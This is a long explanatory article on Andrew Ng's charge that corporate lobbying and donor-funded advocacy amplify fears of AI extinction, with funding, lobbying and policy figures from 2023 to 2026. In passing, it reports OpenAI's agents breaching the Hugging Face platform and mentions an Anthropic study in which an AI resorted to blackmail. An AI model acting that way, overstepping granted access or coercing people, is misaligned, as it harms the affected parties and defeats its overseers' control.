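# Andrew Ng's charge that well-funded lobbying amplifies fears of AI doom

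## What Ng said about who gains from fear of AI

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, has argued since 2023 that people and organisations with something to gain are spreading the fear that AI will cause human extinction, and that this fear leads to bad policy. He co-founded the deep-learning research team Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, and was chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese search company Baidu, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). After leaving Baidu in 2017, he launched the course provider DeepLearning.AI and the startup incubator AI Fund, as Vara reported in *Andrew Ng, the Authority on A.I* (2018).

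Ng often accuses large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. He argues at length that they promote fear of extinction to obtain rules that burden smaller competitors and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. A second accusation is that non-profits and their wealthy donors amplify fears of extinction beyond what the evidence warrants, and so distort policy. Ng makes only part of this accusation. He accuses non-profits of raising money on invented dangers, but other people make the version that names particular billionaires.

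Ng's charge arose from a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Business Insider noted that the heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, also signed. The statement is a prominent example of extinction-risk advocacy, meaning public and political efforts to persuade people that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that policy should respond. By the autumn Ng was complaining that company lobbyists wanted governments to require licences for large AI models.

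### From puzzlement to accusation

Ng's first response was milder. A week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter The Batch, that he struggled to see "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He said he respected Hinton and Bengio, promised to keep an open mind, and said he would talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

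Ng's June letter hints at a different argument about companies' interests from the one he later settled on. He cited an article by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic calling AI doomerism "a decoy", and added that while regulators worry about AI launching nuclear weapons, they are not passing rules on privacy, transparency or antitrust that might cost technology companies money. On this view, companies gain from fear because it keeps regulation away from them. By October, Ng was arguing that they gain because fear leads to regulation of their rivals. Both could be true of different rules, but only a company that wants a barrier to entry, rather than a distraction, needs a new law.

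He reported back on 25 October, in the Halloween issue of The Batch (2023). He wrote that the arguments he had heard were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He believed that many worried people were sincere, but wrote that others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear". Individuals could turn attention into speaking fees, non-profits could raise funds to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He discussed AI companies separately, writing that they employed lobbyists who were pressing for licences, in some cases because the companies would prefer not to compete with open source.

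A few days later he gave the interview that made the argument famous, and in the published quotations he now blamed only the companies. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him telling John Davidson of the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies, which he did not name, "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said the fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists".

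Hinton replied on X that Ng was describing a big-tech conspiracy, and that he himself didn't fit it because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Business Insider reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. Hinton's reply is a good argument against the word "creating". Some of the most prominent people warning of extinction had no company to protect, so corporate lobbying cannot be the whole origin of the fear. His reply is weaker against the narrower claim that companies exploit a fear others sincerely hold, and Ng's next statement was closer to that claim. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks would help technology lobbyists get stifling regulations enacted.

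In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter written in November during a week of meetings with business and government leaders in San Francisco, Ng repeated that some companies are exaggerating the risks and again included non-profits in the charge, adding "as well as some nonprofits and individuals". He also made a point missing from the October list, that the exaggeration "creates cover" for legislators to pass laws in the name of safety that will hamper open source. On stage at one of those meetings he was blunter, speaking of "lobbyists' attempts to shutter open-source" (World Economic Forum transcript, 2023).

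### The Senate statement

Ng gave the fullest version of his argument on 6 December 2023, when he took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he again said that some people who promote extinction fears are sincere, then described "numerous incentives to create hype around AI fear" for large companies, non-profits and individuals.

| Who Ng accuses | Motive he alleges | Means | Harm to policy |
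|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Protection from new entrants and open-source software | Hyping fear to win licensing or heavy reporting rules | Rules that "pull up the ladder" and lock in the market |
| Non-profits | Donations | Conjuring "phantoms" and raising funds to fight them | None stated separately; in the November letter, cover for laws that hamper open source |
| Individuals | Visibility, speaker fees and other benefits | Loud public claims of harm | None stated separately; in the November letter, the same cover |

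Of Ng's accusations, only the one against companies fully explains how policy goes wrong. It covers who acts, why, what specific request they make to government and who benefits, and anyone can check it against what the companies asked for. His case against non-profits rests only on their incentive to raise money by warning of danger. Charities that warn of real dangers have the same incentive, so it cannot by itself show that this danger is imaginary. To show that, Ng relied on his separate judgement that he could see no plausible path to extinction, a risk he put at roughly one in ten million over a century.

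Ng used the rest of the statement to explain why he thought licensing would favour incumbents. He distinguished AI technology, meaning a trained model that could serve many purposes, from applications such as a medical device or a chat service. He argued that regulating models by size made as little sense as regulating electric motors by horsepower. A motor of either two or a hundred horsepower can go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so he thought it more sensible to regulate the device or the drone. He made the same criticism of a recent White House executive order, which used the amount of computation behind a model to measure its risk. He proposed scaling duties with an application's riskiness and the number of people it reaches, and requiring more transparency of the largest platforms. Such rules would fall mainly on big companies, while a threshold based on model size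 could apply to an open-source developer with hardly any users.

Ng also gave explanations for the fear that do not involve anyone's financial interest. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he wrote that people tend to overestimate the probability of vivid and very unlikely disasters, and that "even some AI scientists" do so. When he wrote about fear being amplified, he blamed the "media environment" rather than donors, because he thought it rewards sensational statements and neglects balanced ones.

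### From 2024 to 2026

After December 2023, Ng hardly mentioned non-profits in his account of who gains from fear of AI. In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, published in The Batch (2024) on 31 January, he blamed "a number of large businesses and individuals" for telling the media and governments that AI is scary and might end in extinction. "Unfortunately they succeeded," he added. That autumn, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He complained that people had co-opted the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little basis in science, and that this left room for "lobbying that can enrich a small number of people", whom he did not identify.

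His Halloween letter of October 2024, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, is his most careful treatment of motive. Ng listed five incentives:

- Companies training large models want regulatory burdens on their competitors.
- Entrepreneurs impress investors by hinting that their product is powerful enough to destroy the world.
- Alarm is a cheap way to get attention.
- A company or a legislator can play the saviour.
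- New compliance duties create customers for anyone selling help with compliance. Here he pointed to what he called a conflict of interest on the part of an unnamed "prominent backer" of SB 1047.

The list does not include fundraising by non-profits. Ng then described a slower process, which need not involve lying, in which a person makes a mild warning, enjoys the praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent with it. He conceded that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess" and said he therefore preferred to argue about policies.

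Ng's letter of March 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, was harsher. In it he described an "anti-AI coalition" and, for the first time, a deliberate method. He wrote that organisations were surveying the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI", a reference to a British message-testing study, and that lobbyists, politicians, companies and attention-seekers then spread the results. This is the closest he comes to describing organised advocacy outside the companies. Yet his example of propagandists benefiting "their own organizations" at the public's expense was big AI companies trying to block open-source rivals. He also said he respected the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely concerned about extinction, however deeply he disagreed.

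By then he regarded the extinction argument as beaten. In his June 2026 letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he wrote that "many lobbying attempts" had used science-fiction narratives, including extinction, to impose burdensome requirements on those who train models, and that beating back the resulting regulations had taken a lot of work. But Anthropic's Mythos model had become so good at finding flaws in software that Ng called the security danger "a legitimate risk" and backed a White House order responding to it. He worried that this real danger would give lobbyists "an even more powerful weapon" than the science-fiction narratives had.

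In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, brought the extinction debate to a mass audience, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing it again. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted this claim with The Next Web's own reporting, which had found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination. Coxon's case is also awkward for Ng, as Hinton's was three years earlier, because Coxon had quit and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

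### How far Ng goes on funding

Ng's explicit complaints about non-profits date from about six weeks in the autumn of 2023, in his October letter, his November letter and his Senate statement. In March 2026 he made a similar but vaguer complaint about "organizations". He doesn't name a donor, a foundation or a sum of money in these or any other known statements, though he could have done so in posts on X, which search engines only partly index.

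Other people have named the funders. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fortune (2024) reported that during the fight over SB 1047, Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, was shown a list of the bill's supporters that included groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and several large donors to AI safety work come from it. The same article listed Ng as a critic of the bill itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump administration adviser on AI, made the broadest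 accusation, blaming "propaganda money" for turning American opinion against the technology. Fortune (2025) explained that the money he meant comes largely from effective altruists.

Ng is fairly close to these critics socially and politically. He thanked Tan by name after the SB 1047 veto and Sacks after the June 2026 order, and he credited the blog AI Panic, whose author Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes about the movement's donors, for alerting him to the British study. But he has not adopted their claim, which differs from his own. In Ng's account, non-profits invent a danger and donors respond to it, which makes the donors something like the victims of a sales pitch, while in Sacks's, the donors come first and their money produces the alarm. Grant records are direct evidence for testing Sacks's claim, but they are of little use for testing Ng's, which depends on whether the people running the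 non-profits believe their own warnings.

### The harms he alleges

Ng also argues that exaggerated fear of AI does damage whoever spreads it, and his first example was students. In the October 2023 letter, he wrote that high-school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they wanted no part in that. In the Senate statement, he made the broader claim that students and society both lose when people who would have done well in the field stay out of it. His evidence is anecdotal. He did not say how many students had raised this concern and cited no enrolment figures. He also had a stake in the business whose reports he was passing on, because Kira Learning is in AI Fund's portfolio.

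The second harm is distraction. Ng told the Senate forum that Congress and the White House have "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that worry about catastrophe "may distract them" from AI products that are risky now. He had reason to say only "may", because he had written a few weeks earlier that the subject mostly drew eye-rolls from senior US officials. He thought the European Union was more susceptible to such worries.

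Ng most often returns to the harm of restricting open-source models. In October 2023 he argued that a licence requirement would impede open-source development and "dramatically slow down innovation". In November he added that countries other than the United States would suffer most, because American companies hold so much of the talent and technology and other countries rely on open software to catch up. By 2026 he was also objecting to laws that would make a model's developer liable when somebody else misuses it. In the March 2026 letter he wrote that oil companies had spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that the plants that were never built meant millions of premature deaths from air pollution. This comparison is his gravest warning about paid-for fear, and it also illustrates his charge of regulatory capture, because it concerns established businesses frightening the public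 about a competitor. The loss he described was in the past, whereas most of the restrictions he feared on open-source AI were still proposals.

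## The money behind extinction-risk advocacy

Ng never names the donors, so the evidence for his funding charge comes from other people. In 2023, Politico's reporters traced grants to congressional offices and think tanks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt of AI Panic, a communication researcher, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of extinction and their donors. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reports the largest funding total. Critics of the funding disagree about regulation. Several of the experts who complained to Politico wanted Congress to regulate AI companies more strictly and thought talk of extinction was getting in the way, whereas David Sacks wants the industry left largely alone.

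### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, including some at think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. The three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

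Funding fellows is the most direct way a donor could carry a message into policy, because a fellow can brief a senator and help write a bill. Open Philanthropy's web page listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

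Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and rejected the idea that it or its grantees were after money. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

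The reply about screening is weaker for the first group of fellows than for later ones. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Such an invitation tends to attract like-minded people even if nobody screens them.

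Horizon has grown since. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Some fellows had supported or researched export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour, while others had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. Senator Jim Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped to shape his chip-export bill. So there is good evidence that the donors bought access for people likely to share their interests, but nobody has yet identified a clause in a law that a fellow added on a donor's behalf.

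### Think tanks and newsrooms

Grants to established institutions work more slowly, by paying for experts whom legislators later call to testify and for reports that carry an institution's name instead of a donor's. Politico reported that in April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, $5.5 million to study potential risks from advanced AI, followed in May by $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. Both institutions said donors had no control over their findings.

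In late 2022 the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. A few months later it organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that set off Ng's complaints. This is about as close as the record comes to the simplest form of the funding charge, in which a donor gives money and the alarm follows. But the grant supported the organisation that collected the signatures, and it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio agreed with the statement.

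The episode closest to ordinary lobbying involved Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist. In April 2023, the month of RAND's first grant, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and stressed that it was not a RAND report. RAND said he asked for secrecy because the draft was not final, and that the grants did not influence its recommendations.

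The funding charge overlaps with the charge of regulatory capture, since OpenAI's Sam Altman was also asking Congress to require licences. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help to entrench the leading companies. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies, not start-ups. The companies with ties to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted against it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

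Donors have taken a similar approach to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Such fellowships could amplify extinction fears by acquainting more reporters with the arguments and the people making them. They give donors less influence than Senate placements do, because an editor reviews the reporter's work before it is published.

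### Paying to reach the public

For about a decade, donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, but their newer spending is aimed at the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described how safety groups now sponsor online creators with large audiences. ControlAI is a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI. All the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

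The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

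This is the best evidence that money amplifies the message, because views can be counted. It is weaker evidence that money changes what the messenger believes. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told reporters that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the exaggeration can also be explained more simply by the competition for views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said one of his flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail buried in an Anthropic research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Titles like that attract viewers on YouTube whether or not a donor is involved, which fits Ng's remarks about attention-seeking better than his charge about funding.

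In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The institute said it chose those states because people there were already feeling AI's economic impact. The campaign coincided with a declaration, endorsed by trade unions, churches and conservative broadcasters, whose themes included human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability. The campaign plainly aimed to change public opinion and policy, but the institute, which controlled the wording of its ads, emphasized what AI might take away from people and gave extinction little prominence.

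Donors have also paid for coordination among advocacy groups. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reported that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. She raised the grant because the centre's co-founder, Tristan Harris, appears in the documentary *The AI Doc* as a voice between the doomers and the optimists. The grant is small compared with RAND's, but its stated purpose supports the charge of organised amplification more directly than any research grant does.

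### The study Ng cited

Safety groups were testing messages well before Ng complained about it in 2026. In *AI X-risk in the news*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, described having people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing media items. Weiss-Blatt accused the Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety of tailoring fear to their audiences. According to a summary of her argument in the newsletter Ben's Bites, "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

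The British study that Ng cited without naming in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* is almost certainly the trial that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, ran in March 2026. Ng's source for the study was AI Panic, which ran a post that spring, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, about a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*

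The lab stated its purpose openly in its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It proposed to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders "can use immediately", and to advise at least two advocacy organisations on their messages. It asked for $52,750, including $13,175 to recruit participants. It is unclear who paid. The lab's listed funders over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Climate Emergency Fund and the craigslist Charitable Fund, but none of the billionaires whom Weiss-Blatt and Sacks name.

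The trial had 3,467 British participants. The researchers registered their plan in advance, assigned people at random to read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. A technology founder gives the scores in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay urging safety campaigners to change their approach:

| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
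| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The best message scored exactly 100, so the index is probably relative, and a score of 14 probably doesn't mean 14% of people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

In an earlier test with a similar result, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme. They suggested that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential change, and can't see themselves in a story where everybody dies. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

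Ng read the British study correctly. It supports his complaint that some organisations look for whatever message will move people, since the lab said it was doing this when it asked for money. Whether that is propaganda depends on whether the messages are true, and Ng himself called AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic. The results are harder to reconcile with the charge that rich donors have amplified extinction fears in particular. By 2026, researchers sympathetic to the cause were telling campaigners that extinction was the message least worth funding.

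### What the totals count

Three very different sums circulate as the price of "AI doom", and critics often use them as if they measured the same thing.

| Total | What it counts | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $336 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety, including technical research | Apparently to about 2023 | Outside observers, from published grants |
| More than $1 billion | Several donors' spending to study or reduce existential risk from AI | Cumulative, to November 2025 | Weiss-Blatt |
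| $5.9 billion | All grants by Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's later name), plus other donors' giving and political donations | Cumulative, to 2026 | Bull Moose Project |

Even the smallest of these includes a lot of laboratory work. Redwood Research, for instance, studies how to keep AI systems under control, and OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant pays for research and is more than four times the cost of the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign.

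Weiss-Blatt's figure covers more donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) lists Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in 2022, so part of the billion dates from that year or earlier. The total combines efforts to "study" the risk with efforts to reduce it, and does not separate out spending on persuasion. Weiss-Blatt publishes her newsletter for free, and it is not clear that anyone paid for her count.

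The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion is much broader. According to the summary of *The $43 Billion Machine*, grants by Coefficient Giving account for $3.9 billion of it, about two thirds. Much of that foundation's giving has nothing to do with AI. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health and development (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). That gift alone is about three times the $336 million figure for AI safety. Another $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, is political donations, which cover every issue the donors care about. The donors include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

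The "$43 billion" in the title includes $37.8 billion that donors have pledged but not yet given, much of it from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Those pledges are not legally binding and their value rises and falls with the company's, but they could still change how much funding is available. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new money.

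The group's press release is worded less carefully than its summary. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti, the group's president, described the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". By the group's own figures, nine tenths of it is not political giving. Buzzetti also applied the 99.8% figure for Democrats to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, while the summary applies it to the entire $611 million.

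It is unclear who paid for the report. A technology blogger pointed out in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which President Trump gave $1 million. He saw the group as taking part in the fight it described.

Nobody has published a figure for how much of this money goes to lobbying, in the ordinary sense of pressing legislators for a particular measure, but the documented cases give a rough idea of scale. Horizon's seed money and its 2023 grant come to $14.7 million. The total rises to about $35 million with RAND's AI grant, the Center for AI Safety's grant, the Future of Life Institute's advertising, a year of its payments to creators and the grant for "messaging cohesion". That is 3.5% of Weiss-Blatt's billion and 0.6% of the Bull Moose total.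 Including the Georgetown centre's $97 million would raise the shares to about 13% and 2%. The list is certainly incomplete, but most of what is on it paid for research, salaries and publicity, so the share spent on lobbying itself is smaller still.

A small share of the money, spent on persuasion, can still buy a lot of influence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Critics would do better to examine what such spending achieved than to quote the largest funding total.

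### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks based his complaint about "propaganda money" on Weiss-Blatt's research. In a November 2025 post on X, he called the donors' network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence of its effect on American opinion, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The foundation described its grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This defends its intentions but doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's structural point that an "ecosystem" of hundreds of groups, which she calls "top down", can look like a popular movement while relying on a handful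 of donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister", and that sharing a vocabulary did not prove coordination. Weiss-Blatt herself allows for at least one exception, the protest group Stop AI, which she describes as loosely organised volunteers without the usual funding.

Sacks's polling comparison is weak evidence for his theory. China and the United States differ in their media, their politics and their recent economic growth, and any of these could affect how people answer a question about AI. If his theory were right, Americans would also have picked up the donors' particular fear of extinction, but Adelstein observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control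 of AI had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about existential risk. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

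## Spending on the other side, and what policy resulted

Safety advocates usually answer complaints about their donors by pointing out that the companies resisting AI safety rules have far more money. In August 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* compared the $144 million that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received in 2022 with the roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023 alone.

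The two numbers measure different things. The $144 million covers everything the safety groups did, including laboratory research. The $94 million probably includes lobbying on other subjects by organisations that listed AI among their topics, since Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million for all of 2025, a record year.

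### Registered lobbying

US law requires organisations to disclose their spending on federal lobbying, so the two sides can be compared more fairly. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $71 million in lobbying by eight large technology companies in 2025. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Raw Story give figures for individual companies from that count. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was not among the eight, but Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives its spending for one quarter. On the safety side, Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* gives about $420,000 for the lobbying arm of the non-profit that published the extinction statement, though the wiki's automated check could not confirm the number.

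| Organisation | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Multiple of the Action Fund's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | 63 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | 40 |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | 24 |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | 12 |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | 7 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.3 million in the third quarter alone | 3 (one quarter against a full year) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | About $420,000 | 1 |

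The largest spending ratios overstate the gap because the biggest companies also lobby on many issues besides AI. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Google's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety bills. OpenAI is a better comparison because AI is its whole business, and it outspent the Action Fund about seven to one.

The gap was narrower in 2024. Growth rates reported by Particle.news imply that OpenAI spent about $1.8 million that year and Nvidia a little over $600,000, although Google and Microsoft were each already above $10 million. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. A second safety group, the small non-profit Center for AI Policy, spent about $406,000 between December 2023 and the end of 2024, according to disclosures listed by Legis1, or about two-thirds of Nvidia's 2024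 total.

Both safety groups began registered lobbying only in the last four months of 2023, months after the extinction statement came out in May. Any influence safety advocates had when Washington was most alarmed therefore didn't come from the kind of lobbying that appears in these filings.

The filings leave out most of what critics of either side complain about. On the U.S. Senate form, filers give a good-faith estimate of their lobbying income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The estimate excludes the safety side's research grants, think-tank funding, sponsored videos and salaries for the Horizon fellows in Congress, as well as the companies' election spending, gifts to think tanks and political favours. Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, described some of these favours in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom,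 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee.

Counting the grants would narrow the gap, but the companies would still have spent more. Safety donors have spent a documented total of about $35 million over several years on fellows, advertising and similar persuasion. The first five companies in the table reported about $61 million of lobbying in 2025 alone.

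Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it is an AI company that favours stronger safety rules. It now has the largest lobbying budget in favour of such rules. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.6 million on lobbying, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's total for that quarter was nearly four times what the Action Fund spent in all of 2025.

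### The industry campaign of 2024

In May 2024, seven months after its investigation of the Horizon fellows, Politico described an opposing lobbying campaign. IBM and Meta led a loose alliance that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico concluded that the campaign was working, and Obsolete later quoted the passage.

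As evidence, Politico cited a change in what particular lawmakers said. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced AI was really so dangerous.

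Ng also reported from Washington that May that legislators' attention had shifted from guardrails to investment, and he welcomed the change. He had spent the previous autumn urging it, so he had reason to think that better arguments had persuaded them. Politico's account puts more weight on money and access, but it does not show that lobbying changed Lieu's mind, just as the Horizon grants do not show that a fellow changed a senator's. Lieu's demand for a specific threat was reasonable and resembles Ng's own complaint that the extinction arguments were vague. Still, anyone who regards donor-funded fellows as evidence of distorted policy has to regard months of meetings with IBM the same way.

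### SB 1047

The two sides then clashed over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and exposed them to liability if they failed to do so.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gives the fullest account of who was behind it. Wiener got the idea partly from gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed AI. Three groups co-sponsored the bill:

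- The Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the technical expertise.
- Encode Justice, a youth group that teenagers had founded, campaigned for it.
- Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and the bill included one.

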